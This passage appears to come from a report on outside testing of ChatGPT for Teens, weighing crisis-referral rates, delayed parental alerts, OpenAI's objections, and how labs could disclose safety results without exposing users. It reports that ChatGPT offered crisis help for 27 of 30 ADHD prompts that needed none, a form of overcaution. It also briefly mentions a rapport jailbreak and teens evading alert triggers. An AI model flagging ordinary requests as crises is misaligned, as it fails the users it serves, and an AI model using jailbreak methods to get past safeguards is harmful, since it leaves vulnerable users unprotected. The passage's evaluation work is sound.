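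Some of the reported decline may be due to chance. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts called for crisis help. The share of replies to these prompts that offered any such help fell from 77 to 74 per cent, a difference of about six prompts, which could easily be random. The share that named a hotline fell from 33 to 23 per cent, which is less likely to be due to chance. Whether or not the launch made things worse, 74 per cent is far below the Institute's 95 per cent standard, and that shortfall matters more than the decline.

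OpenAI told reporters that the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work in practice. The testers had discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, for up to an hour, without triggering an alert to parents. OpenAI's clearest objection was that a parent's and a teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. It added this requirement to its help page only after seeing a draft of the assessment.

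The Institute checked and found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its conclusion that alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations, because the only four alerts it received went to accounts it had tested for weeks. But those accounts had also had time to finish linking. The new accounts linked for more than three hours are better evidence for the Institute's view, though it doesn't report how many there were. It could settle the question by linking new accounts a day before testing them.

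OpenAI also said that its system can take up to two weeks to recognise a teenager who has registered as an adult (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). The Institute had tested this for seven days. On crisis referrals, OpenAI cited a larger set of internal data, which showed that ChatGPT had displayed more hotline information to under-18s during the period. But that number can rise because more teenagers are using ChatGPT, or because it offers hotlines when nobody needs them. The Institute found that ChatGPT offered crisis help for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which called for it. To answer the criticism, OpenAI would have to publish the share of real crisis conversations in which ChatGPT offered help.

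Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it reviews, as ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes. But it had not been able to test the teen version by launch day, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. The Institute now asks OpenAI for access before and after each release. With earlier access, it might have learned about the three-hour delay before running its tests rather than when OpenAI reviewed the draft.

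### Privacy and attackers

Labs have good reasons to withhold some of the data outsiders might want. The conversations that matter most for studying emotional reliance are about loneliness, delusions or suicidal thoughts, and a month of them can still identify a user after names are removed. Outsiders can avoid this problem by replaying public chats, but people rarely discuss these subjects in conversations they know researchers will publish.

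A lab can publish totals without exposing anyone's conversations. To verify the totals, auditors could work inside the lab's systems on conversations from users who have consented. They would read some of the replies that the grader flagged, to find false alarms, and far more that it passed, to find missed failures. Users who consent may differ from those who don't, so the audit would be a better check on the grader than on the overall rate.

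Publishing details of a test can also help people defeat it. Anyone could copy the messages that succeeded in a rapport jailbreak, which is a strong reason not to release them, but a failure rate reveals no method, so there is less reason to withhold it. A lab could also train its next model on published test conversations, and good scores on that test would then mean less.

Parental alerts are a harder case. The Institute wants OpenAI to publish what triggers them, but a teenager who knew the triggers could avoid setting off an alert. OpenAI could instead publish how quickly alerts arrive and what share of staged crises trigger one, while an outside tester keeps the staged conversations secret.

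A similar arrangement would work for forecasts. Before launch, a lab would publish its predicted rate and deposit the grader and its instructions with a regulator. After release, the regulator would confirm that the lab used the same grader to measure the actual rate. The EU's AI Office already receives confidential reports on new models, so it could fill this role without giving attackers anything to copy.
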